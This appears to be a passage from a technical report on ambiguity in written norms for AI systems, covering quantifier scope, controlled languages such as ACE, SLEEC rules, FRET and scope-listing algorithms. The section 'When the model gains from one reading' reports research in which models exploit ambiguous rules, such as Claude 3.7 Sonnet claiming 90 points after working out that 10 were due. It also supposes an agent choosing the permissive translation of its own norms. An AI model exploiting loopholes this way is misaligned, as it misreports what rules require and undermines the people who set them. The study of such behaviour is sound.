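The models became much more flexible when the prompt included translated examples of the ambiguity. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave them ten examples and varied how many used each reading. For quantifier scope, one model's answers matched the proportions in the examples almost perfectly. If three of the ten examples had the common-dog reading, it gave that reading about 30% of the time. So an engineer who writes a few sample translations to show a model the right format may also be choosing how it will read every later norm.

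Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, asked models to rewrite ambiguous sentences so that each reading was explicit. Human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts, compared with 90% of those by linguists. Only about 8% of the ambiguous examples involved scope, so these figures are mostly evidence about other ambiguities. People in the study often disagreed when they had to give one answer about an ambiguous sentence, but when they saw the readings written out, 94% on average accepted all the correct ones.

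Models also do better when they are given the possible readings. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) gave models a sentence with a paraphrase of each reading and had them choose. Some models matched people's preferred reading more than 90% of the time. This was clearly better than the 2023 results, though the task was easier. Later benchmarks require models to write every reading as a formula.

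### Language models and language learners

Fang and colleagues compared models with people in English and Chinese. Linguists have traditionally held that Chinese sentences of this kind allow only surface scope, although some experiments suggest that speakers can also get the inverse reading. They wrote 60 sentences in each language, half like "Every child climbed a tree" and half like "A child climbed every tree". They paired each sentence with two stories, one fitting the surface reading and one fitting the inverse reading. For "Every child climbed a tree", the children climb three different trees in the surface story and take turns climbing the same tree in the inverse story.

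Instead of asking the models what the sentence meant, they measured how unexpected it was to the model after each story. A lower score means that the sentence was less surprising, which they took as a preference for that reading. They tested seven models, all small or old by 2025 standards, including two versions of Llama, one trained mainly on English and the other adapted to Chinese. The English Llama's scores on the English sentences are typical:

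| Sentence | After the surface story | After the inverse story | Preferred reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every child climbed a tree | 3.1 | 3.4 | Surface |
| A child climbed every tree | 4.4 | 4.0 | Inverse |

People prefer surface scope for both sentences, and in English the preference is stronger for "A child climbed every tree". The models preferred inverse scope for that sentence, which surprised the researchers. Different children climb different trees in both of the stories the models preferred, so the models may have favored stories of that kind for either sentence rather than choosing a scope.

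The human data came from an earlier experiment in which native speakers and learners of each language rated how well the sentences fitted similar stories. Fang and colleagues scored how closely each model's pattern of responses matched each group's. On the Chinese sentences, the models resembled English-speaking learners of Chinese more than they resembled native speakers. People accepted inverse scope less readily in Chinese than in English, but most models didn't show this difference.

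They also briefly tested DeepSeek-R1, a newer and much larger model, by asking it to state the probability of each sentence after its story. It preferred surface scope in 96.7% of the Chinese cases and over 73% of the English ones, which is closer to what people do. The change of method makes the comparison with the older models uncertain, but the result suggests that an engineer can't assume a new model will have the same default reading as the last one.

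A model may not have a single default reading. *Not What You Meant* (2026) studies a related ambiguity in what "not" means within a set of rules. "Not approved" can mean that an approval is known to be absent, or only that nothing in the rules establishes one. Across 120 prompts that left the meaning open, no single reading explained all of any model's answers. For the two strongest models, the best-fitting readings matched 90 of the 120 answers. An engineer who infers a model's usual reading from a few tests could therefore get a different one for the next norm.

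### When the model gains from one reading

A model that recognises both readings may choose the one that suits its assigned goal. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction or rule that conflicted with it. In one test, the model had to keep as many gold rings as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 such trials. When asked what the user wanted, it always answered more than one.

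That test is about whether one ring is enough. It doesn't test scope, because "some" is the same quantifier in the same position on either interpretation. The researchers also used 36 stories about loopholes, but few of these depend on a quantifier. Their one systematic test of scope used rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean (A ∧ B) ∨ C or A ∧ (B ∨ C). Because it tests the scope of "and" and "or", it is only indirect evidence about "every" and "all".

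In this test's card game, a typical rule gives a player 10 points for a card that is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The model draws a black, heart-shaped card with an H. The card earns 10 points under the reading (diamond ∧ white) ∨ H and 90 under diamond ∧ (white ∨ H). Claude 3.7 Sonnet first worked out that it should get 10 points, then looked for another interpretation because its instructions were to get as many points as possible, and claimed 90.

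A model that always placed the brackets the same way would sometimes gain points by chance. To rule this out, Choi and colleagues also ran each case with the points swapped, so that a fixed habit would pick the higher-scoring reading only half the time. Of the three commercial models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, though it was still far from choosing the higher-scoring reading every time. These models nearly always applied the rule correctly when both readings gave the same result, and they correctly identified that the opponent would prefer them to get fewer points, so their gains are hard to explain as misunderstanding.

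A similar test with tax rules is less convincing because several models answered that the government would prefer the taxpayer to pay the lower rate, sometimes reasoning that high taxes can reduce revenue. Under that assumption, there is no conflict between the government and the taxpayer for the model to exploit.

Norms often have the same form as the card rules. For example, "The agent may share a record if the user is an adult and has consented or a court has ordered it" permits the agent to share a child's record under a court order if "or" has the wider scope, but not if "and" does. An agent instructed to share as many records as possible would benefit from the permissive reading, and if an engineer asks it to translate its own norms, it can choose the formula that permits more sharing. A company that translates a regulator's norm is in much the same position.

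### Did the author mean what most people hear?

Encoding the reading that most people take can still misinterpret a norm. Even in the clearest group of sentences from radio and television, where somebody had just stated the positive version, listeners did not favor the "not all" reading in 9 of 59 cases. These figures also describe only listeners' interpretations, because nobody asked the speakers what they had meant.

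Attali and colleagues made the speaker's meaning certain in only two short passages, which they wrote to check that participants were paying attention. In one, the speaker says that every board member didn't like a proposal and adds, "Not even a single one of them liked it." Only 53% of participants chose the correct side of the slider for both passages. The researchers excluded the other participants from the analysis and suggest that they may have been inattentive, had trouble with English or found the task difficult. Readers of a norm may have the same problems.

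A more basic objection is that a listener who relies on plausibility looks for the reading that is probably true. That makes sense for statements, but norms often demand something that isn't true yet. Suppose companies share the data of 90% of their users, and a regulator who wants to stop them writes, "All users' data will not be shared." With three users in place of the three marbles, the model's listener is 99% confident that the regulator means "not all". If companies shared the data of only 10% of users, the figure would be 43%. So the more common the practice is, the more confident this listener becomes that the regulator doesn't want to end it.

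The model's designers built it for descriptions, so this isn't a fault in it. They also point out that speakers and listeners have different aims, since a speaker usually wants to say something the listener doesn't already expect. A regulator has even more reason to do so, because a norm that everyone already follows changes nothing.

The calculation could be adapted to norms by replacing the probability that a situation is true with the probability that the author wants it. But the engineer would then need to know what the author wants, which the calculation was supposed to determine. Other evidence can help, such as the purpose stated in the regulation's preamble. If that purpose is to end the trade in personal data, "none" is much more likely.

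Plausibility is more useful when a reading would be impossible to follow. "A doctor will be on duty in every clinic" can't require one doctor to be in every clinic at once, and authors seldom intend impossible requirements. A hospital that writes "All staff will not have access to patient records" surely means "not all", because nobody could treat patients otherwise. The hospital example also rules out always choosing the strictest reading.

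Some people would say that the author's private intention matters less than what the audience reasonably understood, particularly when a company makes a promise to its users. On that view, surveys of ordinary readers are direct evidence of what a norm means. But courts don't always agree with ordinary readers. In another of Randall's experiments, people took "with permits" in sentences like "Cars and trucks with permits are allowed" to apply to both kinds of vehicle 89% of the time. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about the scope of a modifier in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), where a statute listed three kinds of sexual offence, followed by "involving a minor or ward". The Court applied the phrase only to the last offence. Justice Kagan, dissenting, applied it to all three, appealing to "the completely ordinary way that people speak and listen, write and read".

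## Can norms be written in a restricted English that has only one reading?

An author can try to write a norm that has only one meaning. Drafting guides list risky words and suggest safer ones. Controlled languages go further by allowing only sentences that follow a fixed grammar, so that a program can translate each sentence into exactly one formula.

### "All", "each" and plurals

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) discusses the sentence "All persons have a unique national insurance number." It can mean that each person has their own number or that everybody shares one. Replacing "all persons have" with "each person has" leaves only the sensible meaning. The paper's rule is to use "each" for a property of every member of a set and "all" for a property of the whole set. By this rule, "All agents have a supervisor" should become either "Each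 agent has its own supervisor" or "All agents share one supervisor".

Plurals cause the same problem even without "all". "Students enroll in six courses per term" is about each student, while "Students enroll in hundreds of courses per term" is about the whole student body, and readers can tell only because they know how universities work. Berry and Kamsties (2005), in *The syntactically dangerous all and plural in specifications*, advise writers not to use the plural when they describe each member of a set. The handbook describes a post office clerk who weighed two envelopes and told one of its authors, "Both cost $1.50." He gave her $2.00 and expected change, but she wanted $3.00.

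The advice helps only if readers notice the difference, and Randall's experiments with "each element" suggest that they often don't. Even the experts' handbook, which criticises a hotel sign that reads "Any electrical appliance is not allowed in the pool area", lists the ambiguous "All electrical appliances are not allowed in the pool area" among the correct alternatives. In the collection of British texts described earlier, "all … not" meant "not all" more often than "none". Another listed alternative, "Each electrical appliance is forbidden in the pool area", is safer because it has no "not".

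Tjong, Hartley and Berry, in *Extended Disambiguation Rules for Requirements Specifications*, give 27 numbered rules for writers, including naming whoever performs an action, replacing "eventually" with a measurable time, and replacing "A unless B" with "if not B, then A". "Everyone will be treated fairly" breaks the rule about naming who acts, so a writer might change it to "The bank shall treat each customer fairly." The timing rules wouldn't flag either version, because they apply to vague time words and neither sentence contains one.

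Rewriting can also change what a requirement means. One specification requires all login attempts to be secure and gives encrypted passwords as an example. Tjong and colleagues rewrote this as "Every login attempt shall be done with an encrypted password." A fingerprint login could satisfy the original but not the rewrite. They stress that only the person who owns a requirement can explain what it means, and they think the rules may be most valuable as a source of questions for that person.

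### Word order in Attempto Controlled English

Researchers at the University of Zurich designed Attempto Controlled English (ACE) for writing software specifications. Its sentences look like ordinary English, but each has only one translation into first-order logic. According to Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules*, a quantifier's scope begins where the quantifier appears and normally runs to the end of the sentence. Earlier quantifiers therefore have scope over later ones, which gives every sentence its surface reading.

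In ACE, "Every agent can prevent a breach" allows a different breach for each agent. An author who means one common breach has to write "There is a breach that every agent can prevent." Scope follows word order even when the result is implausible, so "A doctor works in every clinic" means that one doctor works in all of them. To allow a different doctor in each clinic, a hospital would write "Every clinic has a doctor."

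ACE has similar rules for other ambiguities:

| Sentence | Meaning in ACE | How to express the other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two girls lift a table. | They lift it together | Each of two girls lifts a table. |
| A cat is an animal. | At least one cat is an animal | Every cat is an animal. |
| John enters a card with a code. | John uses a code to enter the card | John enters a card that has a code. |

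"And" also binds more tightly than "or" unless a comma precedes the "and". So if the condition for sharing a record is that "the user is an adult and has consented or a court has ordered it", a court order alone is enough to share a child's record.

Schwertel's *Controlling Plural Ambiguities in Attempto Controlled English (ACE)* gives two reasons why ACE's interpretation rules use only grammar and never context. The same construction must always get the same interpretation, and programs could not reliably use the knowledge that people bring to a sentence. The system shows the writer a bracketed paraphrase, such as "John {enters a card with a code}", and the writer either accepts it or rephrases the original sentence.

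ACE requires a passive sentence to name its agent with "by", so the writer of "Everyone is treated fairly" has to add an agent or switch to the active, as in "The bank treats every customer fairly." But if no earlier sentence has introduced a bank, "the bank" in ACE means "a bank", and the norm is true as long as some bank treats every customer fairly. Using the bank's name avoids this problem.

ACE is much less helpful with time. The version Schwertel describes allows verbs only in the simple present and excludes modal verbs such as "must". Version 6.7 accepts "can" and "it is necessary that", but the first-order logic behind ACE lacks the temporal operators G and F. A writer can therefore fix the order of the quantifiers and still leave open whether fairness is due once or always.

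### From principles to rules for a care robot

SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, take a different approach. They restrict the shape of a whole rule instead of every sentence in it. Beverley Townsend of York Law School and colleagues introduced them in 2022, with a method that lawyers, ethicists and engineers can use together. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, summarise it in four steps:

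1. Identify the broad principles that apply.
2. List what the robot can do.
3. Write a preliminary rule.
4. Look for conflicts between the rule and the robot's capabilities, resolve them, refine the rule, and repeat this step until none remain.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of turning a general principle into a specific rule for a care-home robot. The principle is that the robot should treat users in a way that ensures their privacy and autonomy, which is about as general as "everyone will be treated fairly". The full rule that results requires the robot to open the curtains when the user tells it to. If the user is undressed, the robot must instead leave them closed and tell the user why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it must open them.

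Every SLEEC rule follows this pattern, with as many exceptions as the authors need:

IF C₀ THEN O₀, UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁, UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂.

Each C is a condition and each O is an obligation.

### Translating "unless"

Troquard and colleagues first remove an ambiguity in "tells", because the user *asks* for something and the robot *says* something. They then give each piece of information a letter:

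- **a, d, h:** the user asks for open curtains, is dressed, is highly distressed.
- **o, n, s:** the robot has a duty to open the curtains, a duty not to open them, a duty to say why.

The notation uses a separate letter n instead of ¬o because having a duty not to open the curtains is different from having no duty to open them.

The hardest word is "unless". Troquard and colleagues follow the logician W. V. O. Quine and translate "A unless B" as ¬B → A, or "if not B, then A". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" then means only that she attends if she isn't in Rome. Listeners tend to infer that she doesn't attend if she is, but the translation leaves this out because a speaker can add, without contradiction, that Ana may still attend remotely from Rome. By a test that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed, this shows that the inference isn't part of what the sentence means.

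The curtain rule needs this weaker meaning. If the robot had a duty to open the curtains exactly when the user isn't undressed, it could never have that duty when the user is undressed. But the last exception creates that duty when an undressed user is highly distressed, so the rule would contradict itself.

"In which case" adds what happens if B is true, so "A unless B in which case C" becomes (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C). Troquard and colleagues place each exception inside the one before it:

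IF C₀ THEN (O₀ UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE (O₁ UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂)).

Applying the definition twice and merging the conditions gives

(C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁) ∧ (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂).

For the curtains, C₁ is "undressed", or ¬d, and the final formula is

(a ∧ ¬¬d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

Since ¬¬d is equivalent to d, a robot asked to open the curtains must open them if the user is dressed or highly distressed. Otherwise, it must keep them closed and explain. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) builds on a translation of SLEEC rules into classical logic to select a system's obligations while it is running.

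### The pattern has two readings

The brackets in this translation are a choice. Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, points out that researchers also use another bracketing, in which the last exception overrides everything before it:

IF C₀ THEN ((O₀ UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁) UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂).

An office agent might be given the rule "when a report is ready, send it to the client, unless it contains personal data, in which case ask a manager, unless the client has closed the account, in which case delete the report." If a report contains no personal data and the client has closed the account, the agent's action depends on how the rule is bracketed. With Troquard and colleagues' brackets, the agent sends the report, because the closed-account exception applies only to reports with personal data, while with the other brackets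 it deletes the report.

The curtain rule doesn't show this difference because its main rule and last exception require the same thing. A distressed user who is dressed gets open curtains under either bracketing. Mirani calls the two bracketings equivalent from a computational perspective and chooses the one that gives the last exception priority, but then presents Troquard and colleagues' formula, which follows the other. Specialists can evidently lose track of a scope ambiguity even when using a pattern meant to prevent such ambiguities.

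In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) prefer to drop "unless". They write the curtain rule as: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them. The order of the conditions is definite, but the rule leaves out the user's request, presumably because they take it for granted. Taken literally, it makes the robot open the curtains whenever the user is dressed, even at midnight.

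They also note that "highly distressed" is vague, that bracketing cannot fix this, and that users differ about what counts as dressed. They propose numerical scores for such terms. In one example, a sock scores 0.12 and a hat 0.11, together well below the 0.8 needed to count as dressed.

### Who is undressed, and when?

The formula for the curtains is propositional, so it has no quantifiers or terms for individuals. It works for one user and one set of curtains. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule as a logic program with predicates, where d(X) means X is dressed. The program derives a duty to open the curtains if some X both asks and is dressed.

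Suppose Ana and Ben share a room, and Ana, who is dressed, asks for open curtains while Ben is changing. The program derives a duty to open them because it checks only whether the person who asked is dressed. Whoever wrote "the user" probably imagined one resident per room. Protecting Ben requires a quantifier in the exception, as in "unless anyone in the room is undressed".

In another of their examples, a waiting-room system calls the next number unless the next person has agreed to give way to people with a particular disability and someone further back has that disability and wants priority. If two people further back qualify, the English rule doesn't determine which goes first. The program stops searching after one match, so it calls whichever of them comes first in its data.

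The formula also has no temporal operators. It gives the robot a duty to open the curtains but no deadline. Troquard and colleagues leave it to a planning program to ensure, for example, that the curtains open at some time in the future. As with the duty to report a data breach, no finite record could show a violation. The formula also doesn't specify whether the duty still applies if the user undresses before the robot reaches the window.

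### Adding deadlines

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define a SLEEC language with time. A rule has the form "when trigger then response". The trigger is an event, such as a camera starting, and it can include conditions on measures, which are values the system can look up at any moment, such as whether a person is nearby. The response is an event that must or must not happen. Two of their rules for a firefighting drone are, with translations into the notation used here:

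- **when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds:** G ((CameraStart ∧ personNearby) → F[0,2] SoundAlarm), with time in seconds
- **when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes:** G (SoundAlarm → G[0,5] ¬GoHome), with time in minutes

"Within" means "at some point in the interval" for a required event and "throughout the interval" for a forbidden one. The writer therefore can't confuse ¬F with F¬. The keyword "otherwise" adds a fallback duty, such as requiring a drone to fly home if it fails to sound its alarm within two seconds. Writers can settle the bracketing problem by using curly brackets to show what each exception applies to.

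The language requires a time limit for every prohibition, so that no rule disables an event permanently. That suits a drone, but it makes "The agent never shares customer data" awkward to write, because the writer has to choose a triggering event and a time limit.

Getir Yaman and colleagues applied the language to the drone and to a robot that helps people get dressed. They translate the rules into a notation for processes in which time passes in one-second steps. A model checker can then look for conflicts between the rules or determine whether a model of the robot follows them. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) is a tutorial for engineers on the whole process, from collecting rules to verifying a design.

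### What LEGOS-SLEEC checks

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) translates timed SLEEC rules into a version of first-order logic and proves that the resulting formula has a solution exactly when some trace satisfies all the rules. The translation uses quantifiers over things such as occurrences of events, but a rule's author still cannot write "for every customer".

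Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a tool based on this translation. It looks for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering a rule always leads to a violation of some rule |
| Situational conflict | Triggering a rule leads to a violation in some situations |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would allow nothing new |
| Restrictiveness | The rules make some desirable behaviour impossible |
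| Insufficiency | The rules allow some undesirable behaviour |

For example, one rule for a care robot requires it to call the emergency services within five minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it to call them for ten minutes after it finds someone on the floor who doesn't consent to the call. If the smoke alarm sounds one minute after the robot finds the person, the robot must call by minute six but may not call until minute ten.

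In a preliminary study, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, wrote 233 rules. The tool found 40 problems in them. The participants complained that an early version didn't point out typing errors and showed them too much irrelevant information.

Kolyakov and colleagues then tested an improved version with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. On average, the four took 43% less time to understand and resolve a conflict than with the old version, and 52% less to deal with an insufficiency. These numbers are only a rough guide, because each person used the two versions on different cases and the new one also completed words automatically. They also don't measure whether the repaired rules are the intended ones.

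The checks miss conflicts that depend on the meaning of event names. Feng and colleagues give the example of two rules for a low battery, one requiring MuteNotifications and the other SendUserWarning. A muted robot can't deliver a warning, but the software treats the names as unrelated symbols and finds no conflict. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about the two events, it correctly identified the contradiction. They use software to filter GPT-4's suggestions for logical inconsistencies, then ask people to review them.

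### Scopes and timings in FRET

NASA's Formal Requirement Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates requirements written in a restricted English into LTL with time limits. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) extends it to SLEEC rules. A writer can begin a rule with a scope, such as "in", "before" or "onlyAfter" some condition, and can give each obligation its own timing, such as "immediately", "always", "eventually" or "within" a period. The extended tool uses Troquard and colleagues' bracketing to turn a rule with n exceptions into n + 1 ordinary FRET requirements.

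FRET can also check whether requirements are realizable, meaning that some system could satisfy them whatever its environment does. This is stricter than consistency, which needs only one situation in which all the requirements are true. In a care-home example, one requirement forbids a robot from opening the window in freezing weather, and another requires it to open the window when a dressed resident asks. These are consistent because the robot can satisfy both on a warm day, but they aren't realizable because a dressed resident may ask when it is freezing. FRET reports this case.

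Mirani and colleagues' quick fix is to have the robot obey only when it isn't freezing. The set of norms then passes, and the tool generates 13 test cases for it. The fix also makes warmth more important than the resident's wishes, which is a decision for the care home to make.

The extension doesn't yet support fallbacks with "otherwise" or checks for redundancy. Its published example uses true-or-false variables with no individuals and leaves the optional scope and timing slots empty. Mirani's earlier extension of FRET could express who asked for which window, but unlike the newer one, it made every obligation take effect immediately.

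### "Everyone will be treated fairly" as a SLEEC rule

In the timed SLEEC language, a bank could write its norm as:

**when ApplicationReceived then FairDecision within 14 days unless documentsMissing then RequestDocuments within 2 days**

The original sentence left many questions open. The language forces the writer to answer only some of them.

| Question | Answer in this rule | Does the writer have to decide? |
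|---|---|---|
| Is it a duty or a forecast? | A duty | Yes, the response is always a requirement |
| On which occasions does it apply? | Whenever an application arrives | Yes, every rule needs a trigger |
| What has to happen? | A decision | Yes, the response has to be a defined event |
| By when? | Within 14 days | Only for prohibitions |
| Are there exceptions? | Missing documents | No |
| Who is "everyone"? | Applicants | Only indirectly, by choosing the trigger |
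| Whose application does a decision settle? | Not specified | No, this stays hidden |
| What is fair, and compared with whom? | Not specified | No, the name FairDecision hides it |

The rule improves on the original by including a duty to decide, so the bank can't comply by ignoring every application. But suppose Ana applies on day 1 and Ben on day 2, both with complete documents, and on day 3 the bank makes one fair decision, about Ana. That decision comes within 14 days of both applications, so the bank has complied even if it never answers Ben. Events in this language carry no values, so nothing links a decision to the applicant. The rule has therefore lost the original's ∀x, even though it looks more precise.

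An engineer can restore the link by giving each application its own copy of the rule, with its own events. ACE could express the link directly, because its sentences can refer back to the same customer, but its logic has no operator for the 14 days.

### Choosing a reading without noticing

Berry and colleagues call it "unconscious disambiguation" when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind and never notices the others. A fixed sentence pattern can have the same effect on a writer. Somebody who starts a rule with "when" has to name an event, and a bank employee will probably think of an application first. The finished rule then no longer protects former customers whose records the bank sells, a case the vague original left open.

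Defenders of fixed patterns can reply that the patterns make the choice visible. A reviewer can see the word ApplicationReceived in the rule and ask why it covers only applicants. Nothing in "Everyone will be treated fairly" shows the reviewer that somebody has to choose an occasion. ACE's bracketed paraphrases also make the choice of reading visible, and tools such as LEGOS-SLEEC have a definite rule to check.

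This reply is convincing for anything that has its own place in the pattern, such as the trigger, the deadline and the exceptions. It is weaker for the missing link between Ben and his decision, which a reviewer will notice only if they know that events carry no values. It is also weaker for the order of the exceptions, because a reviewer who doesn't know which bracketing the tool uses will see nothing wrong.

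Berry and colleagues observe that two people communicate well if both or neither of them know the rules of the language, but run into trouble if only one does. A bank that published its norms in ACE would create this problem, because it would know the rules and its customers wouldn't. "A customer has a right to appeal" has exactly one meaning in ACE, that at least one customer has the right, but nearly every customer would read it as a promise to all of them.

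## Can software list every reading before choosing one?

Most people who write norms will never learn a controlled language, and companies have already published many principles in ordinary English. An engineer can leave each principle as written, have software list its possible readings as formulas, and ask someone to choose one. This helps only if the list includes the intended reading and is short enough for a person to check. Linguists have developed ways to derive such lists from a grammar since the 1970s, and engineers now also use language models to generate them.

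### One sentence structure, two formulas

A grammar-based program parses a sentence into a tree that shows which words belong together, then follows the tree to combine the words' meanings. Some ambiguous sentences have several trees. In "John enters a card with a code", "with a code" can describe the card or how John enters it, so the program produces two formulas. "Every agent can prevent a breach" has only one tree. As lecture slides from Saarland University explain, the method then yields only one reading and misses others, because a noun phrase's place in the sentence doesn't determine the scope of its quantifier.

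In 1975, the linguist Robin Cooper proposed a remedy now called Cooper storage. The program puts a variable where a quantified noun phrase appears and sets the quantifier aside in a store. After assembling the rest of the sentence, it takes the quantifiers out one at a time, in any order, and wraps each one around the formula built so far.

| Step | Formula so far | Still in the store |
|---|---|---|
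| Assemble the sentence | CanPrevent(x, y) | every agent x, a breach y |
| Take out "a breach" | ∃y (Breach(y) ∧ CanPrevent(x, y)) | every agent x |
| Take out "every agent" | ∀x (Agent(x) → ∃y (Breach(y) ∧ CanPrevent(x, y))) | nothing |

The quantifier that the program takes out of the store last has the widest scope. If the program takes out "a breach" first and "every agent" last, it gets the reading in which the breach may differ from agent to agent. The reverse order gives the reading with one breach common to all agents.

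### Counting orders and counting meanings

A sentence with n quantifiers has n! possible orders, which is 2 for two quantifiers, 6 for three and 120 for five. Some of these orders don't correspond to any reading. *An Algorithm for Generating Quantifier Scopings* (Hobbs and Shieber, 1987) gives the example "Every representative of a company saw most samples", whose three quantifiers have six possible orders but only five readings.

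The impossible order puts "most samples" inside the scope of "every representative" and "a company" inside the scope of "most samples". The company could then differ between samples, so Ana might represent one firm for the first sample she saw and another for the second. But "of a company" helps specify which people the sentence is about, and a formula has to specify those people before it describes what they saw. The phrase can therefore stay with "representative" or move to the front of the formula.

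More orders can be ruled out when a sentence has more quantifiers. Hobbs and Shieber also discuss a sentence that begins "Some representative of every department in most companies" and goes on to mention a few samples of each product. It has five quantifiers, and only 42 of their 120 orders are possible. Cooper's original method didn't exclude the other 78, and for each of those it produced a formula containing a variable that no quantifier governs. Hobbs and Shieber's algorithm avoids this by never taking out a quantifier while it is still inside another noun phrase whose own quantifier hasn't been taken out.

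Burchardt, Koller and Walter report in *Other Traditional Solutions* (2003) that a 1988 revision of Cooper storage also solved the problem. But a method that excludes impossible readings can exclude real ones too. A Saarland University exercise applies a version of the revised method to a sentence about company researchers who saw a sample. In all three resulting formulas, "a company" has scope over "every researcher", so they concern the researchers of one particular company. They omit the plausible reading, which is about every researcher at any company.

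Two of the three formulas are also equivalent, because they differ only in the order of two ∃s. Swapping neighbouring ∀s doesn't change the meaning either, so both orders for "Every user will receive every notice" mean the same thing. Hobbs and Shieber left such duplicates in their lists. Moran's *Quantifier Scoping in the SRI Core Language Engine* describes a program that generates the orders from most to least preferred and drops the less preferred of two equivalent ones.

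No program can recognise all duplicates, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two first-order formulas are equivalent. Programs use rules that catch the common cases, and some possible rules are safe only under certain conditions. For example, merging ∀x G T(x) with G ∀x T(x) deletes a reading if the bank's customers change over time and ∀x covers only current customers.

### What a grammar would list for the bank's norm

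Hobbs and Shieber's algorithm also lets a quantifier fall inside or outside the scope of "not", which gives "Everyone isn't here" two readings. Their examples ignore tense, but a program could treat "will" the same way. If its dictionary translates "will" as F, "Everyone will be treated fairly" gets two readings, ∀x F T(x) and F ∀x T(x).

Those are only two of the norm's six basic meanings. The rest depend on what "will" means, so somebody has to add "always", "again and again" and "from some day on" to the dictionary as meanings of "will". The program can then produce all eight formulas and merge them into six. It still won't list the readings that cover only current customers or only loan decisions, because no word in the sentence corresponds to E(x) or D(x), so the list is complete only relative to the grammar and dictionary used to produce it.

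The list will also include readings that nobody would intend. One reading of "I've met a child of every man in this room" is that a single child has all the men as fathers, and it stays on the list because only knowledge of the world rules it out. Hobbs and Shieber wanted the full list anyway, partly as a benchmark for programs that try to guess the best reading directly.

### Leaving the order open

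A program can also postpone the listing by storing the pieces of the formula without putting them in order. Linguists call the result an underspecified representation. For the sentence about breaches it would contain:

- ∀x (Agent(x) → …)
- ∃y (Breach(y) ∧ …)
- CanPrevent(x, y)

A constraint requires CanPrevent(x, y) to end up inside both of the other pieces. The pieces can then fit together in two ways, one for each reading. Fox and Lappin credit Cooper with pioneering this approach. Blackburn and Bos's *Underspecified Representations* presents a later version, hole semantics, as the most sophisticated of four solutions to scope ambiguity.

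Radó and Bott explain in *Underspecified representations of scope ambiguity* that one compact underspecified representation replaces a number of readings that grows explosively. An engineer can also add the author's decisions as constraints. For example, if a sentence has 42 readings and its author says that the companies come first, the program adds that constraint without writing out the orders it excludes.

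But a monitor can't check a formula with gaps, so somebody has to fill them before the norm takes effect. The norm's author may never have decided how to fill them. Radó and Bott cite evidence that people work out a sentence's meaning only as far as they need to, and someone drafting a principle for a website may not need to decide between one breach and several.

### "Reach B or reach C while avoiding A"

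Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, built a program that lists the readings of instructions for robots. Their main example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", where the letters stand for regions on a map. "While avoiding A" can belong to "reach C" or to the whole choice, so this sentence, unlike the one about breaches, has more than one tree. The program works in three stages:

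1. **Parsing.** A statistical parser scores the possible trees, and the program keeps up to 40 of the best instead of only the top one.
2. **Composition.** Each phrase has a fixed template. "Reach B" becomes F B, "avoiding A" becomes G ¬A, "while" becomes ∧, and "within 10 seconds" supplies the interval [0,10]. The program combines the templates by following each tree.
3. **Merging.** The program discards incomplete formulas, rewrites the others in a standard form and merges those that come out the same. It adds up the scores of the trees behind each formula and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.

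For the example, it returns two formulas:

- **Avoid A if going to C (68%):** F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)
- **Avoid A either way (32%):** F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

A robot that drives through A and reaches B after eight seconds satisfies the higher-scoring formula but violates the either-way formula. The either-way formula is stricter, because any trace that satisfies it also satisfies the higher-scoring one.

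A norm for a customer-service agent could have the same structure: "Within a day, refund the customer or escalate the complaint while keeping the account details private." If the last phrase applies only to escalation, an agent that pays the refund is allowed to publish the account details.

### Twelve instructions

Fushimi and colleagues tested the program on 12 instructions and compared its output with readings they had identified by hand. Seven instructions had one reading each, such as reaching B within ten seconds, or reaching B and then C. The program returned exactly one formula for each of these, so keeping many trees didn't add duplicates to its lists. For the five ambiguous instructions, it returned all 14 readings and no others.

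| Instruction, in short | Readings | Score of the top reading | Score for avoiding A throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 s, B or C, avoiding A | 2 | 68% | 32% |
| B within 10 s or C within 15 s, avoiding A | 2 | 86% | 14% |
| B within 10 s, then C within 15 s, avoiding A | 2 | 99% | 1% |
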